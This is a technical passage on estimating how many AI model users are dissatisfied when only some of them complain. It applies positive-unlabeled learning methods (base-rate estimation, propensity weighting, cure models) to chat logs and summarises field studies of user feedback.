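Bekker and Davis report in their survey that tree induction and a kernel method were the most accurate in a comparison on 11 datasets, but the kernel method could run only on small subsets of the data. Garg and colleagues found that both methods perform worse on data with many dimensions, which text usually has. Best bin estimation reduces each conversation to one score, so it is probably the easiest to apply to a chat log. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses it to estimate the base rate in preference training for a model that writes medical reports.

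Many papers do not include a method for estimating π. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026), for example, assumes that π is known and refers readers who do not know it to estimators from 2015 to 2021.

### When no conversation is certain to dissatisfy

If no anchor exists, these estimators settle on the worst kind of conversation and treat it as one. Zhu and colleagues show that methods that rely on irreducibility then estimate

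π / (highest value of d(x))

instead of π. The estimate of c is too low by the same factor.

Suppose that only half the users are dissatisfied even in the worst kind of conversation. This kind accounts for 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations, and with c = 25%, 250 of its 1,000 dissatisfied users complain. The other 8,000 conversations contain the remaining 1,000 dissatisfied users and 250 complaints. The highest complaint rate is now 250/2,000 = 12.5%. An estimator that treats this kind as an anchor estimates c at 12.5%, half its true value, and π at 0.05/0.125 = 40%, double its true value. A longer log would make the team more confident in these estimates without correcting them.

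The error carries over into training. With c = 12.5%, Elkan and Noto's weighting gives all 1,750 silent conversations of the worst kind a weight of 1, so they count entirely as bad examples, although 1,000 of these users were satisfied. Counting silence as approval would mislabel the other 750 as good, so for this kind of conversation the correction creates more wrong labels than it removes. Kiryo and colleagues found that a slightly high base rate did little harm, but they tested values up to 20% too high, and here the base rate is 100% too high.

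Matching methods, which scale the distribution of complaints until it fits the whole log, also tend to overestimate π. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) recommends a version that penalizes scaling too far. The penalty removes the bias caused by overlap between the classes, but Bekker and Davis note that this version still needs an anchor.

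Zhu and colleagues give a marketing example in which a company knows a limited number of facts about each customer, and no combination of them makes a purchase certain. An assistant's developers are in a similar position, because a chat log leaves out much of what determines satisfaction, such as what the user already knew and how much the answer mattered. The same wrong date might ruin one user's plans and make no difference to another. If d(x) never exceeds 80% for this reason, the estimate of π will be 25% too high.

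They measured the effect by moving 10% or 20% of the labeled class into the other class, which made the two impossible to separate completely. The table gives the average error in the estimated base rate on a handwritten-digit task, for true base rates from 10% to 75%. The right-hand column gives the same estimators' errors after a correction that uses extra labeled data.

| Estimator | Error, original | Error, corrected |
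|---|---|---|
| Held-out average | 24.0 points | 16.4 points |
| Kernel mean embedding | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Tree induction | 9.6 points | 5.7 points |

The original estimates were too high on average for all three methods. The violation was fairly mild, and the errors would be larger in a log where the worst conversations dissatisfy only half their users.

### Estimating without an anchor

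Zhu and colleagues tested a correction that replaces the anchor with an upper limit on d(x). Suppose the team knows that at most half the users in the worst kind of conversation are dissatisfied. It keeps a random half of those 2,000 conversations and all 8,000 others, which leaves 9,000. The worst kind now makes up 11.1% of the sample but still 50% of the complaints, so an ordinary estimator gives a base rate of 22.2%. Multiplying that by 90%, the share of conversations the team kept, gives the true base rate of 20%.

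A looser limit also improves the estimate. If the team knew only that at most 80% of these users were dissatisfied, the estimate would be 32%, closer to the truth than 40%. Zhu and colleagues prove that a valid limit never makes the estimate worse, apart from sampling error, but a valid limit is difficult to get. If the team knows the exact share of dissatisfied users in one group, it can calculate c as 12.5%/50% = 25%.

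An earlier method, regrouping, needs no such knowledge. Before estimating π, it takes the unlabeled examples that look most like the labeled class and adds them to that class. Zhu and colleagues show that the practical version underestimates π when irreducibility does hold, so a team would have to know whether it has an anchor before choosing this method.

Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, assume instead that two features are unrelated within a class. Suppose that slow responses and late-night use are both more common when users are dissatisfied, but are unrelated among satisfied users. They are correlated in the whole log because dissatisfied conversations have more of both. If the team subtracts the right share of dissatisfied conversations, again using complaints to represent them, the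 correlation disappears from the remainder, and that share is the estimate of π. Sometimes two different shares remove the correlation, and the team then needs another pair of measurements to choose between them.

This method's main advantage is that a team can test its assumption. Hirose and colleagues provide a statistical test that works without labels for both classes, and they say that no such test exists for irreducibility. When π is unknown, the test must use the estimated value, so it is not a fully independent check. Suitable features may also be hard to find, since both must be related to satisfaction but unrelated to each other among satisfied users.

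*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) instead assumes that each feature contributes separately to the difference between the two classes. Under this model and some technical conditions, the estimate of π provably approaches the true value as the data grow. That guarantee would not cover a log in which features matter mainly in combination, for example if short answers please users who ask for facts but annoy users who ask for essays.

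### Whether assistants have anchors

Empty replies and crashes are the most plausible anchors, because hardly anyone who asks a question is satisfied with a blank screen. The team should count only conversations that ended with the failure, because a user who pressed "retry" and then got a good answer may have left satisfied.

Such failures may be rare. If one conversation in a thousand ends in a crash, a log of 10,000 conversations contains about ten crashes, and with c = 25% only two or three of those users complain. A log of a million conversations would contain about 1,000 crashes, enough to measure the complaint rate after a crash to within about three percentage points.

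*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds its own anchor. The algorithm narrows down a set of candidate classifiers and looks for cases that all the remaining classifiers place in the labeled class. It then requests labels for these cases and estimates c as the share that come back labeled. The cases are a true anchor only if one of the remaining classifiers is correct, which is a strong assumption for something as variable as user satisfaction.

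Even a perfect anchor measures only how often users complain about that kind of failure. Applying the result to the rest of the log requires SCAR, which would mean that users complain about a crash as often as about a subtle error. There are reasons to doubt this. A crash is obvious, and the user knows that the assistant is at fault, while someone who merely suspects that an answer is wrong may not feel sure enough to object. (A user who never notices the error may well be satisfied, and would then be excluded from the rate.) Bekker and Davis note similarly that diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. On the other hand, a crash may remove the feedback button, and many users will just reload the page.

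The team will underestimate π if users complain about crashes more often than about problems in general, and overestimate it if they complain about crashes less often. Suppose the true values are c = 25% and π = 20%. The team will estimate π at 10% if users complain about half of all crashes, and at 50% if they complain about one crash in ten. Bekker and Davis note that comparisons of estimators mostly use artificial data made under idealized conditions, so these comparisons cannot show which error is more likely.

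A team can at least check its own log for evidence against SCAR. Under SCAR, any two anchors must have the same complaint rate, and no other group can have a higher one. Suppose users complain after 10% of crashes and 30% of replies in the wrong language. If every crash left the user dissatisfied and satisfied users made few of the complaints, SCAR is false for that log, even if some of the wrong-language replies left users satisfied. Equal rates for two anchors are weaker evidence, because both anchors are obvious failures and users may still complain less often about subtle ones. The team could estimate c directly from a small random sample of conversations in which it knows whether each user was satisfied, by calculating the share of dissatisfied users who complained.

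## Theory when complaining depends on the conversation or the user

The selected at random (SAR) assumption is that the complaint propensity e(x) depends only on features the learner can observe. A dissatisfied user may be more likely to complain about broken code than about a dull poem, or after a year of daily use than on the first day. SAR allows both if the log records the topic and how long each person has used the product. Bekker and Davis (2018) introduced SAR as a weaker alternative to SCAR in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*.

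Under SAR, complaints are a biased sample of dissatisfaction. Bekker and Davis show in their survey that a kind of conversation is e(x)/c times as common among complaints as among all dissatisfied conversations. If a quarter of all dissatisfied users complain, but half of those who got broken code do, then broken code is twice as common among complaints as among dissatisfied conversations. A developer who reads only the complaints will overestimate how much of the dissatisfaction involves broken code.

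### How the ranking can reverse

Under SCAR, g(x) ranks conversations in the same order as d(x), but under SAR it may not. Suppose an assistant can answer a question in two ways. Response A includes a statement that it covers only part of the question, and users who wanted more say so. Response B is wrong but worded confidently, and many users whose problem remains unsolved don't object because they aren't sure of the cause.

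| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are dissatisfied, d | 30% | 60% |
| Dissatisfied users who complain, e | 50% | 10% |
| All users who complain, g | 15% | 6% |
| Naive satisfaction score, 1 − g | 85% | 94% |
| True satisfaction, 1 − d | 70% | 40% |

B dissatisfies twice as many users as A, but the naive model ranks B higher because dissatisfied users of A are five times as likely to complain.

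Correcting for a constant label frequency doesn't help. If the log contains equal numbers of A and B, then c is 0.21/0.90, or 23.3%. Dividing by c gives dissatisfaction rates of 64% for A and 26% for B. Their average, 45%, is correct, but the order is still wrong, and the estimate for A is further from the truth than the naive one. In experiments by Bekker and colleagues, the naive method also sometimes beat methods that assume SCAR. They explain that a SCAR method is designed to put the right number of cases in the labeled class. If it picks the wrong cases, it produces false positives as well as false negatives, whereas the naive method produces mostly false negatives.

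### When the order survives

If e depends on the user and the prompt but not on the response, then g(x) is d(x) times a constant for any one user and prompt, so both put the responses in the same order. A reward model that only has to choose among responses to the same prompt can therefore choose correctly even though SCAR is false.

Comparisons between prompts remain unreliable. If programmers complain about half of their bad answers and poets about a tenth, the assistant will look worse at coding than at poetry even if it is equally good at both. The size of the reward is also distorted, because the naive scores of two responses differ by e times the difference in d. A policy therefore gains five times as much from fixing a failure in code as from fixing an equally bad one in poetry.

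The model's inputs must also include the user features that affect complaining. Suppose half of the users are experts, who complain about 50% of failures, and half are beginners, who complain about 10%. One response dissatisfies 40% of experts and 10% of beginners, or 25% of users overall. Another dissatisfies 20% of experts and 60% of beginners, or 40% overall. The first response draws complaints from 10.5% of users and the second from 8%, so a model without user type as an input ranks the second higher, even though it dissatisfies more users. In effect, the model gives an expert's dissatisfaction five times the weight of a beginner's.

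When e depends on the response, the order can be wrong even for one user and one prompt, as with A and B. Tone is one possible cause. Users may also miss mistakes in a long response, and a response that ends by asking whether it helped may prompt complaints from users who would otherwise have stayed silent.

Some dependence on the response is harmless. The probabilistic gap assumption holds that cases resembling the other class are less likely to carry a label. The gap is the probability of belonging to the labeled class minus the probability of not belonging to it, which is 2d(x) − 1 here, so the assumption amounts to saying that e rises with d. Bekker and Davis give a proof that the order then survives. Take two conversations with d₁ > d₂. By assumption e₁ > e₂, and therefore

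e₁d₁ > e₂d₁ ≥ e₂d₂.

The conversation with more dissatisfaction also has the higher complaint probability. If d₁ = d₂, then e₁ = e₂ and the complaint probabilities are equal, so ranking conversations by g(x) always gives the same order as ranking them by d(x).

The gaps between complaint rates don't match the gaps between dissatisfaction rates. If e, the chance that a dissatisfied user complains, is half of d, the dissatisfaction rate, then dissatisfaction rates of 20%, 40% and 80% produce complaint rates of 2%, 8% and 32%. Each doubling of dissatisfaction quadruples the complaints, so a naive reward exaggerates the difference between bad and very bad responses and barely penalizes mild failures.

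Bekker and Davis consider the assumption natural in many applications, since people are more likely to click on advertisements that interest them more. It is plausible for an assistant too, to the extent that worse failures are easier to notice and more annoying, though confidently wrong answers are an exception. The assumption is stronger than the proof needs, because even if e falls as d rises, the order is preserved as long as the product e(x)d(x) still rises. If 30% of B's dissatisfied users complained, 18% of all its users would complain, and the naive model would correctly rank A above B.

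If users cannot see a failure during the conversation, e(x) is zero, and so is g(x), whatever the value of d(x). Someone who gets a wrong tax figure may discover the error months later and be thoroughly dissatisfied without the log recording it. Reweighting cannot recover such cases because there are no complaints to weight. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires e(x) to be above zero for practically the whole labeled class.

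A user who never discovers an error may count as satisfied. A developer who cares about quality would therefore have to use failed responses, rather than dissatisfied conversations, as the labeled class. The propensity would then be zero for every failure that users cannot detect.

Complaining may also depend on things the log does not record, such as a deadline or a bad mood. The identity g(x) = e(x)d(x) still holds in this case if e(x) means the average over the unrecorded factor, so a team that measured this average in some other way could use it. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, place this case outside SAR and consider modeling impossible unless the missing variables become available, which is slightly too strong. Inferring e(x) from the log does become unsafe, however. If people in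 a hurry rarely complain and mostly ask short questions, the propensity will seem to depend on the length of the question, and it will change whenever the mix of users does.

### Weighting each complaint by its propensity

A developer who knew e(x) could correct for it by dividing each complaint probability by its propensity, which gives 0.15/0.50 = 30% for A and 0.06/0.10 = 60% for B. Bekker and Davis note that the propensity is known when someone understands how the labels were produced, such as when a hospital follows a protocol for deciding whom to test. The nearest equivalent for an assistant may be a rating request that the product shows to a random share of users, but users still decide whether to answer.

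Bekker and colleagues put the correction into the training loss. Let L₁ be a conversation's loss if the right answer is "dissatisfied", and L₀ its loss if the right answer is "satisfied". The conversation then contributes

- (1/e)L₁ + (1 − 1/e)L₀ if the user complained,
- L₀ if the user was silent.

This is the unbiased risk from SCAR with e in place of c. When e = 10%, each complaint gets a weight of 10 as a dissatisfied example and −9 as a satisfied one, because it represents itself and nine silent failures.

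The estimate is correct on average. A dissatisfied user complains with probability e and is silent otherwise, so the expected contribution is

e[(1/e)L₁ + (1 − 1/e)L₀] + (1 − e)L₀ = L₁ + (e − 1)L₀ + (1 − e)L₀ = L₁.

That is exactly the loss that the conversation should have. A satisfied user never complains and always contributes L₀, which is also right.

With 1,000 conversations for each response, A receives 150 complaints that each count double, and B receives 60 that each count ten times. This gives 300 dissatisfied conversations for A and 600 for B, which restores the correct order. Causal inference has long used weights of 1/e, but the usual version weights only labeled cases. Bekker and colleagues point out that this version would not work here, because satisfied users never receive a label and so no weight could represent them. The formula therefore needs its negative term.

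#### The cost of a small propensity

The correction becomes noisy when e is small. A dissatisfied conversation contributes L₀, plus (L₁ − L₀)/e if the user happens to complain. Since the user complains with probability e, the variance of this contribution is

((1 − e)/e) × (L₁ − L₀)².

The first factor is 1 for e = 50%, 9 for e = 10% and 99 for e = 1%. In the example, the estimate of 300 dissatisfied conversations for A would typically be off by about 17, and the estimate of 600 for B by about 73. A team can still tell A from B with errors of this size. But if only 1% of B's dissatisfied users complained, the team would expect six complaints, and each would count as 100 dissatisfied conversations.

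Bekker and colleagues also give a bound on the estimate's error that does not depend on the propensity e. The bound cannot be right when e is small, because their proof assumes that no term exceeds the maximum loss, but a complaint's term can be about 1/e times that large.

If the developer uses ê in place of the true propensity e, each dissatisfied conversation adds a bias proportional to 1 − e/ê. Response B received 60 complaints in 1,000 conversations, so its true propensity of 10% gives an estimate of 600 dissatisfied conversations. Using 5% instead gives 1,200, which exceeds the total, and using 20% gives 300. Guessing too low therefore causes a larger error than guessing too high by the same factor. Only the propensities of dissatisfied users matter, since satisfied users never complain.

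#### What a silent conversation is worth

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), a study of missing diagnoses in health records, applies the same idea to unlabeled cases. It takes Elkan and Noto's weight for an unlabeled case and replaces the constant c with a propensity that depends on the patient. In the notation used here, the probability that a silent user is dissatisfied becomes

w(x) = ((1 − e(x)) / e(x)) · g(x) / (1 − g(x)).

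Among silent users, 17.6% of those who received response A are dissatisfied, compared with 57.4% of those who received response B. Silence after A is therefore fairly good evidence of satisfaction, but a rule that treats all silence as approval is wrong about most of the silent users who received B.

### Two unknowns in one product

A developer rarely knows e(x) and can estimate only the product e(x)d(x) from the log. Under SCAR, this leaves only the scale of d(x) unknown. Under SAR, the order of conversations by d(x) is also unknown, because any difference in the product between conversations could come from e(x).

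Every function d(x) that lies between g(x) and 1 fits the log perfectly, with e(x) = g(x)/d(x). The complaint rates show only that at least 15% of A's users and at least 6% of B's are dissatisfied. Counting silence as approval assumes one of these perfect fits, in which e(x) = 1 everywhere. Bekker and Davis warn that an algorithm designed only to fit the data can settle on this solution.

Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, show that swapping the two factors also leaves the fit unchanged, as does multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it. With the factors swapped, the model's estimates of dissatisfaction would be highest for the conversations in which users are most willing to complain.

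### Learning both factors at once

Bekker and colleagues estimate d(x) and e(x) together with expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting models to the guesses. The developer must first choose the propensity features, which are the features that may influence complaining. The classifier for d(x) may use all features. In terms of complaints, the procedure is as follows:

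1. Train a first classifier that treats silence as satisfaction, and use its outputs to fit a first propensity model.
2. With the current two models, calculate for every silent conversation the probability that its user was dissatisfied. For complaints this probability is 1.
3. Retrain the classifier with these probabilities as weights for the silent conversations, as in Elkan and Noto's method.
4. Retrain the propensity model to predict complaints from the propensity features, giving each conversation a weight equal to its probability of dissatisfaction.
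5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until both the fit and the propensities stop changing.

The method works best when the classes hardly overlap. When they do overlap, Bekker and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier once with the weighted loss, using the final propensities. Minimizing the expected loss directly would be a mistake, because that loss is computed from the model's own predictions, so a model that calls every conversation dissatisfied gets an expected loss of zero. The earlier version by Bekker and Davis lowers the estimated propensities slightly in every round to steer the method away from e(x) = 1.

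Bekker and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets of text, images and tables. They added four artificial yes-or-no features to each dataset and hid labels using propensities between 20% and 80% that depended only on these features. The method ranked cases significantly better than the naive classifier and two methods that assume SCAR, and the number of propensity features made no clear difference.

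They also report that the mean squared error of the estimated propensities was below 0.1 on every dataset but one, and often close to zero. An error below 0.1 is weak evidence of accuracy by itself, because always guessing 50% gives an error of at most 0.09 when the true propensities are between 20% and 80%. The method was also given the exact features that drove the labeling, an advantage in the comparison that a developer would lack.

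Weng and Engelhard used simulations to measure how much this knowledge helps. They generated 4,000 artificial patients with four features each. Two features determined whether a patient had a condition, and the other two determined how soon a doctor would diagnose it. Half of the patients had the condition, and half of those had a diagnosis by the end of the study. The table gives the AUC for identifying the condition.

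| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with all true labels | 90% |
| Expectation-maximization, propensity model limited to the two correct features | 90% |
| Unbiased risk under SCAR | 83% |
| Naive classifier | 81% |
| Expectation-maximization, propensity model with all four features | 57% |

With all four features, the method did little better than chance, and its results varied widely between runs. Weng and Engelhard found that the propensity model had often learned which patients had the condition, leaving the classifier to learn something else. They suggest that the propensity model learns faster because it can work directly from the labels. In a variant where diagnosis was equally likely for everyone with the condition, so that SCAR held, this version's AUC fell to 24%, meaning that it ranked most pairs in the wrong order, while the naive classifier reached 90%. A flexible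 model of complaining is therefore riskier than no model if nothing constrains it.

#### Propensities from a neural network

*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the weighting to deep networks. It scales the weights to add up to the base rate, π, which cancels any error that makes all propensities too low by the same factor. This requires the developer to know π. A penalty during training keeps the propensity network from memorizing which examples have labels.

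PUe raised the accuracy of Dist-PU from 84.5% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 images of vehicles when 72% of the labels came from one of four classes. The gain was only 1.4 points when 86% of the labels came from one class, which Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute to classes with too few labels. There was no gain when the labels were evenly spread. On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where nobody knew the true propensities, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 70.5%.

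These results may not carry over to conversations. The propensity network in PUe is trained to distinguish labeled examples from unlabeled ones, so its output estimates g(x), not e(x). The two are equal when d(x) is 1, and nearly equal for pictures of trucks, because a picture that looks like a truck almost always is one. For responses A and B, weights of 1/g(x) would turn both the 150 complaints and the 60 complaints into 1,000, erasing the difference between the responses. With a single log, the method also needs the complaints to be included in the unlabeled data, as Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend.

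### What could separate the factors in a chat log

Any method that estimates e(x) from the log, including the reward-model method of Wang, Yang and colleagues, must add an assumption that rules out the other explanations. Several assumptions can do this, and they differ in how believable they are for an assistant.

If complaining depends on only a few features, the developer can group the logged conversations by the values of those features. SCAR holds within each group, and Bekker and Davis show that the developer can solve the problem separately for each group if each has an anchor. Suppose that new users complain after 10% of crashes and daily users after 40%, and that every crash leaves the user dissatisfied. If both groups complain in 4% of all their conversations, then new users are dissatisfied in 40% of their conversations and daily users in only 10%.

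Experience with the product plausibly affects whether a user complains. Excluding the response from the propensity features is much harder to defend, because confidently wrong answers can discourage complaints. A developer could add the response's tone as a propensity feature, but would then need an anchor among confident answers. Crashes could not be that anchor because they have no tone. Bekker and colleagues note that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of propensity features, and hope smooth models can make up for groups without an anchor.

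Some methods assume that the propensity e(x) is proportional to d(x). If e(x) = k · d(x), then g(x) = k · d(x)², and d(x) is the square root of g(x)/k. An anchor supplies k, since g(x) equals k where d(x) is 1. With k = 50%, a complaint rate of 8% means that 40% of users are dissatisfied. This assumption always preserves the naive classifier's ranking, so it would also rank A and B in the wrong order. Kumagai and colleagues found that two methods that rely on the naive ranking being right both tended to do worse than their own method when the labeling broke that assumption.

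*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating propensities. The method replaces several common assumptions about labeling with a more general one and combines it with results from robust statistics. In the paper's tests, it was more accurate and faster than earlier methods. The more general assumption excludes fewer logs, but a developer still has to ask whether complaints satisfy it. Even a well-calibrated threshold on g(x) alone cannot flag B without also flagging A.

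**Known confidence scores.** Kumagai and colleagues assume that every labeled case comes with a score for how likely a case like it is to belong to the labeled class. For complaints, this score would be d(x). The propensity is then g(x)/d(x), so each complaint gets the weight d(x)/g(x), which is 2 for response A and 10 for response B, as before.

Kumagai and colleagues prove that the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Any strictly increasing function of the true probabilities still leads to the best possible ranking. Complaints of a given kind appear in proportion to g(x) and the weight divides by g(x), so g(x) cancels out and only the score remains. If the scores for A and B are 0.09 and 0.36, the squares of the true values, the weighted complaints come to 90 and 360, and B still ranks as worse.

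With enough data, the ranking comes entirely from the confidence scores. In their experiments, Kumagai and colleagues mostly took these scores from a classifier trained on 10,000 cases with true labels, twice the 5,000 cases in the training data. On CIFAR-10 the method's average AUC was 86.4%, compared with 80.1% for the naive classifier, but on diabetes records the two were practically equal. When they took the scores from human annotators on another version of CIFAR-10, the method did no better than without them, because the annotators were nearly unanimous.

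For a chat log, a language model could rate how likely each conversation that drew a complaint was to disappoint its user. The ratings would need to be higher for confidently wrong answers than for incomplete ones, so the model would have to recognize errors that users miss or hesitate to report. If it can do that reliably, a developer might simply use its ratings as the reward.

Weng and Engelhard show that mixture cure models are PU models under SAR. Medical statisticians use these models when some patients will never have the event under study, to estimate both who will eventually have it and how long it takes. Patients whose event would have come after the study ended look the same as patients who will never have one, just as silent dissatisfied users look like satisfied ones. The propensity in this PU model is the probability that the event happens before observation stops.

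Timing can make up for not knowing the propensity features. In the simulation described above, a standard cure model with all four features reached an AUC of 89%, compared with 57% for expectation-maximization. Its AUC fell to 59% when the length of observation also depended on the patient's features. Weng and Engelhard conclude that timing is worth modeling only when labeling is selective and nobody can identify the features that affect it. Their example is a set of 33,137 children's health records, each represented by hundreds of abstract numbers. A flexible timing model was best at predicting autism diagnoses in these records, and all the PU methods they tested there beat the naive classifier.

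Developers usually represent conversations by abstract numbers too, and a log records how many turns pass before a complaint. But the analogy fails for users who dislike complaining and would never do it, however long the conversation lasted. A cure model can correct for conversations that ended too soon, but it predicts who will eventually have the event, in this case a complaint, so it would count these users as satisfied.

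The remaining option is to use an outside measurement to find out the truth for some of the unlabeled cases. *The Label Is Not the Disease* uses an independent laboratory test to find people who have a condition that their records don't mention. It then estimates the propensity by checking which of the people known to have the condition have a recorded diagnosis. A team could do the same by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied.

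Estimating e(x) from a user survey is probably the most credible approach for an assistant, because it does not require guessing what makes people complain. It needs many more answers than measuring a constant c. If 1,000 users reply and 20% are dissatisfied, the team has 200 cases for estimating e(x). Dividing them among ten kinds of conversation leaves 20 in each, so the estimate of a true propensity of 10% would have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. The people who answer surveys may also be the same people who complain, which would make the estimated propensities too high.

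### Testing whether complaints are a random sample

Modeling e(x) when it is actually constant has a cost. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk compared a SCAR method with a SAR method on seven datasets where every case in the labeled class had the same 50% chance of a label. The SCAR method was at least as accurate on five of them, and on CIFAR-10 it reached 81.0% against 71.8%. The SAR method also took between about 3 and 14 times as long to train. They therefore developed a statistical test of SCAR, which would work as follows on the example log of 10,000 conversations, with 500 complaints and π = 20%:

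1. Train the naive classifier and rank the silent conversations by its output.
2. Take the 500 complaints and the 1,500 highest-ranked silent conversations as a stand-in for the 2,000 dissatisfied ones.
3. Measure how much the features of the complaints differ from those of the whole stand-in group.
4. Mark a random quarter of the stand-in group as artificial complaints, which satisfy SCAR by construction, and measure the same difference. Repeat this 300 times.
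5. Reject SCAR if the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the artificial ones.

Teisseyre and colleagues tried four ways of measuring the difference and recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which compares the distribution of each feature separately. With this statistic, the test wrongly rejected SCAR in at most 5% of cases on all seven real datasets. When labeling depended moderately on one feature, the test detected the violation in 24% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset, and when the dependence was stronger, it did so in 57% to 100%. A result that does not reject SCAR is therefore only weak evidence that SCAR holds, and Teisseyre and colleagues consider missing a violation more serious than wrongly rejecting SCAR.

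The test also needs the base rate π, and too high a value often made it reject SCAR when SCAR was true. The usual estimators of π assume SCAR and tend to err upward when there is no true anchor, so a team that relies on them may reject SCAR only because the estimate is too high.

A reversed ranking causes a different problem. The stand-in group consists of the silent conversations that most resemble complaints, so it would contain many conversations with response A and few with response B. The naive classifier would already have excluded most of the hidden failures from this group, so the complaints could look like a fair sample of it. A survey that measured e(x) directly for confident and hesitant answers would avoid this problem.

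## Field studies of people who do not complain

*When chatbots fail* (Zhang, Liang and Wu, 2024) identified four reactions among people who had dealt with chatbot failures: looking for support, trying to fix the problem, accepting the failure and withdrawing. Users who accept a bad answer or leave will usually count as silent. To count them, researchers need information that does not depend on complaints. They have used predictions from the text of conversations, users' own labels and, for complaints to a city government, physical inspections.

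### Customers who left no rating

Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, studied a year of online chats between Samsung's customers and its human support agents. After each chat, customers were asked in a survey to rate it from one to five stars. They rated only 16.2% of the 166,843 sessions. Of the rated sessions, 79.7% received three stars or more, which Park and colleagues counted as neutral or positive. Park and colleagues predicted that only 45.5% of the unrated sessions would have received three stars or more.

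The second figure is a classifier's estimate, since nobody knows what the other customers thought. Park and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which processes text word by word, on the 27,057 rated sessions. The input also marked each pause before a reply as short, medium or long. On rated sessions kept out of training, the network found 82.5% of the dissatisfied customers, and 77.6% of the customers it flagged were dissatisfied. These figures and its 81.0% accuracy imply that it also flagged about 20% of the satisfied customers.

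Because of false alarms, a classifier with these error rates would flag about 33% of the raters, although only 20.3% were dissatisfied. It flagged 54.5% of the non-raters. If its error rates were the same for both groups, about 55% of non-raters would be dissatisfied, so the gap would be real. But the error rates may differ. If the classifier wrongly flagged 47% of satisfied non-raters, the two groups would be equally satisfied. This could happen if, for example, busy customers skip both the survey and the closing thanks, and the classifier treats missing thanks as a sign of dissatisfaction.

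A manual check only modestly supports the prediction. Three people read 100 unrated sessions and judged whether each customer was dissatisfied. Park and colleagues compared the majority's judgment with the classifier's and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.296, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the majority and the classifier had each marked about half of the sessions as dissatisfied, they would have agreed on about 65 of the 100. On rated sessions, the kappa between the classifier and the customers themselves works out to about 0.62. The readers disagreed with one another fairly often, with a kappa of 0.508, so some of the mismatch may be their error.

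Silence in this study means the absence of a rating. A customer who argued with the agent for half an hour and then skipped the survey counts as silent, although a team that reads its logs would record a complaint. The figures therefore give a rough label frequency for low ratings, but not for complaints in general. If the predictions are right, 6.7% of dissatisfied customers left a rating of one or two stars, while 25% of the others left a higher rating. If non-raters were as satisfied as raters, both figures would be 16.2%. Counting every session without a low rating as a success would put satisfaction at 97%, whereas the predictions put it at 51%.

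Customers also varied in their willingness to rate. Most were in the United States, but thousands wrote from elsewhere, and only 1–3% of those in countries such as India, Canada and the United Kingdom answered the survey. Those who did answer gave satisfaction scores similar to those in the United States.

### What users of assistants write next

Chat logs contain a richer signal than star ratings because users often react to an answer in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how often this happens in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of conversations. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs, while LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out and compare models. Liu and colleagues read 108 conversations in full and marked every message that contained feedback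 on the previous answer.

| User's message | Contains feedback, LMSYS | Contains feedback, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. Negative feedback could be a rephrased request, a remark that the answer was wrong (with or without a correction), or a request for missing information. The definition is broad enough that a user who asks the assistant to label an axis on a plot has given negative feedback, even if the plot was otherwise fine.

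These percentages cannot serve as complaint rates for all users. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had selected them for labeling feedback, so they probably contain more feedback than usual. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but all had a second message. The table omits anyone who read one answer and left, satisfied or not.

*Reading Between the Lines* defined complaints more narrowly and found a much lower rate. The study covers nine weeks in which 372 Google developers exchanged about 36,000 turns with an internal coding assistant. A language model classified the sentiment of each prompt that followed an answer, and detected negative sentiment in about 7% of all turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in only 0.6% of turns. The users and tasks differ from those in WildChat, but much of the gap between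 7% and the figures in the table probably comes from how each study defines a complaint.

The label frequency c therefore depends as much on how complaints are recorded as on the users. A team that records only button presses will have a much lower c than one that also reads messages. A broad definition of a complaint, such as Liu and colleagues', raises c, but it also counts more messages from satisfied users who only wanted something added.

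#### Complaints that the detector misses

Even when users object, a team has to recognize the objection. In *Reading Between the Lines*, two of the researchers checked 50 turns from each sentiment category by hand and agreed with the model on 85% of the negative turns, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. The neutral figure matters most for interpreting silence. If a quarter of all turns marked neutral carried some sentiment, the model missed sentiment in about 19% of turns, more than twice the 8% in which it found any.

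Liu and colleagues got worse results with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On short excerpts, most of which ended in a message with feedback, it found 69% of the feedback and raised no false alarms. When it had to label every message in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. About 67% of the messages in this test contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have been right slightly more often. If a detector misses 64% of complaints, the label frequency falls to 36% of what it would be if every complaint were detected.

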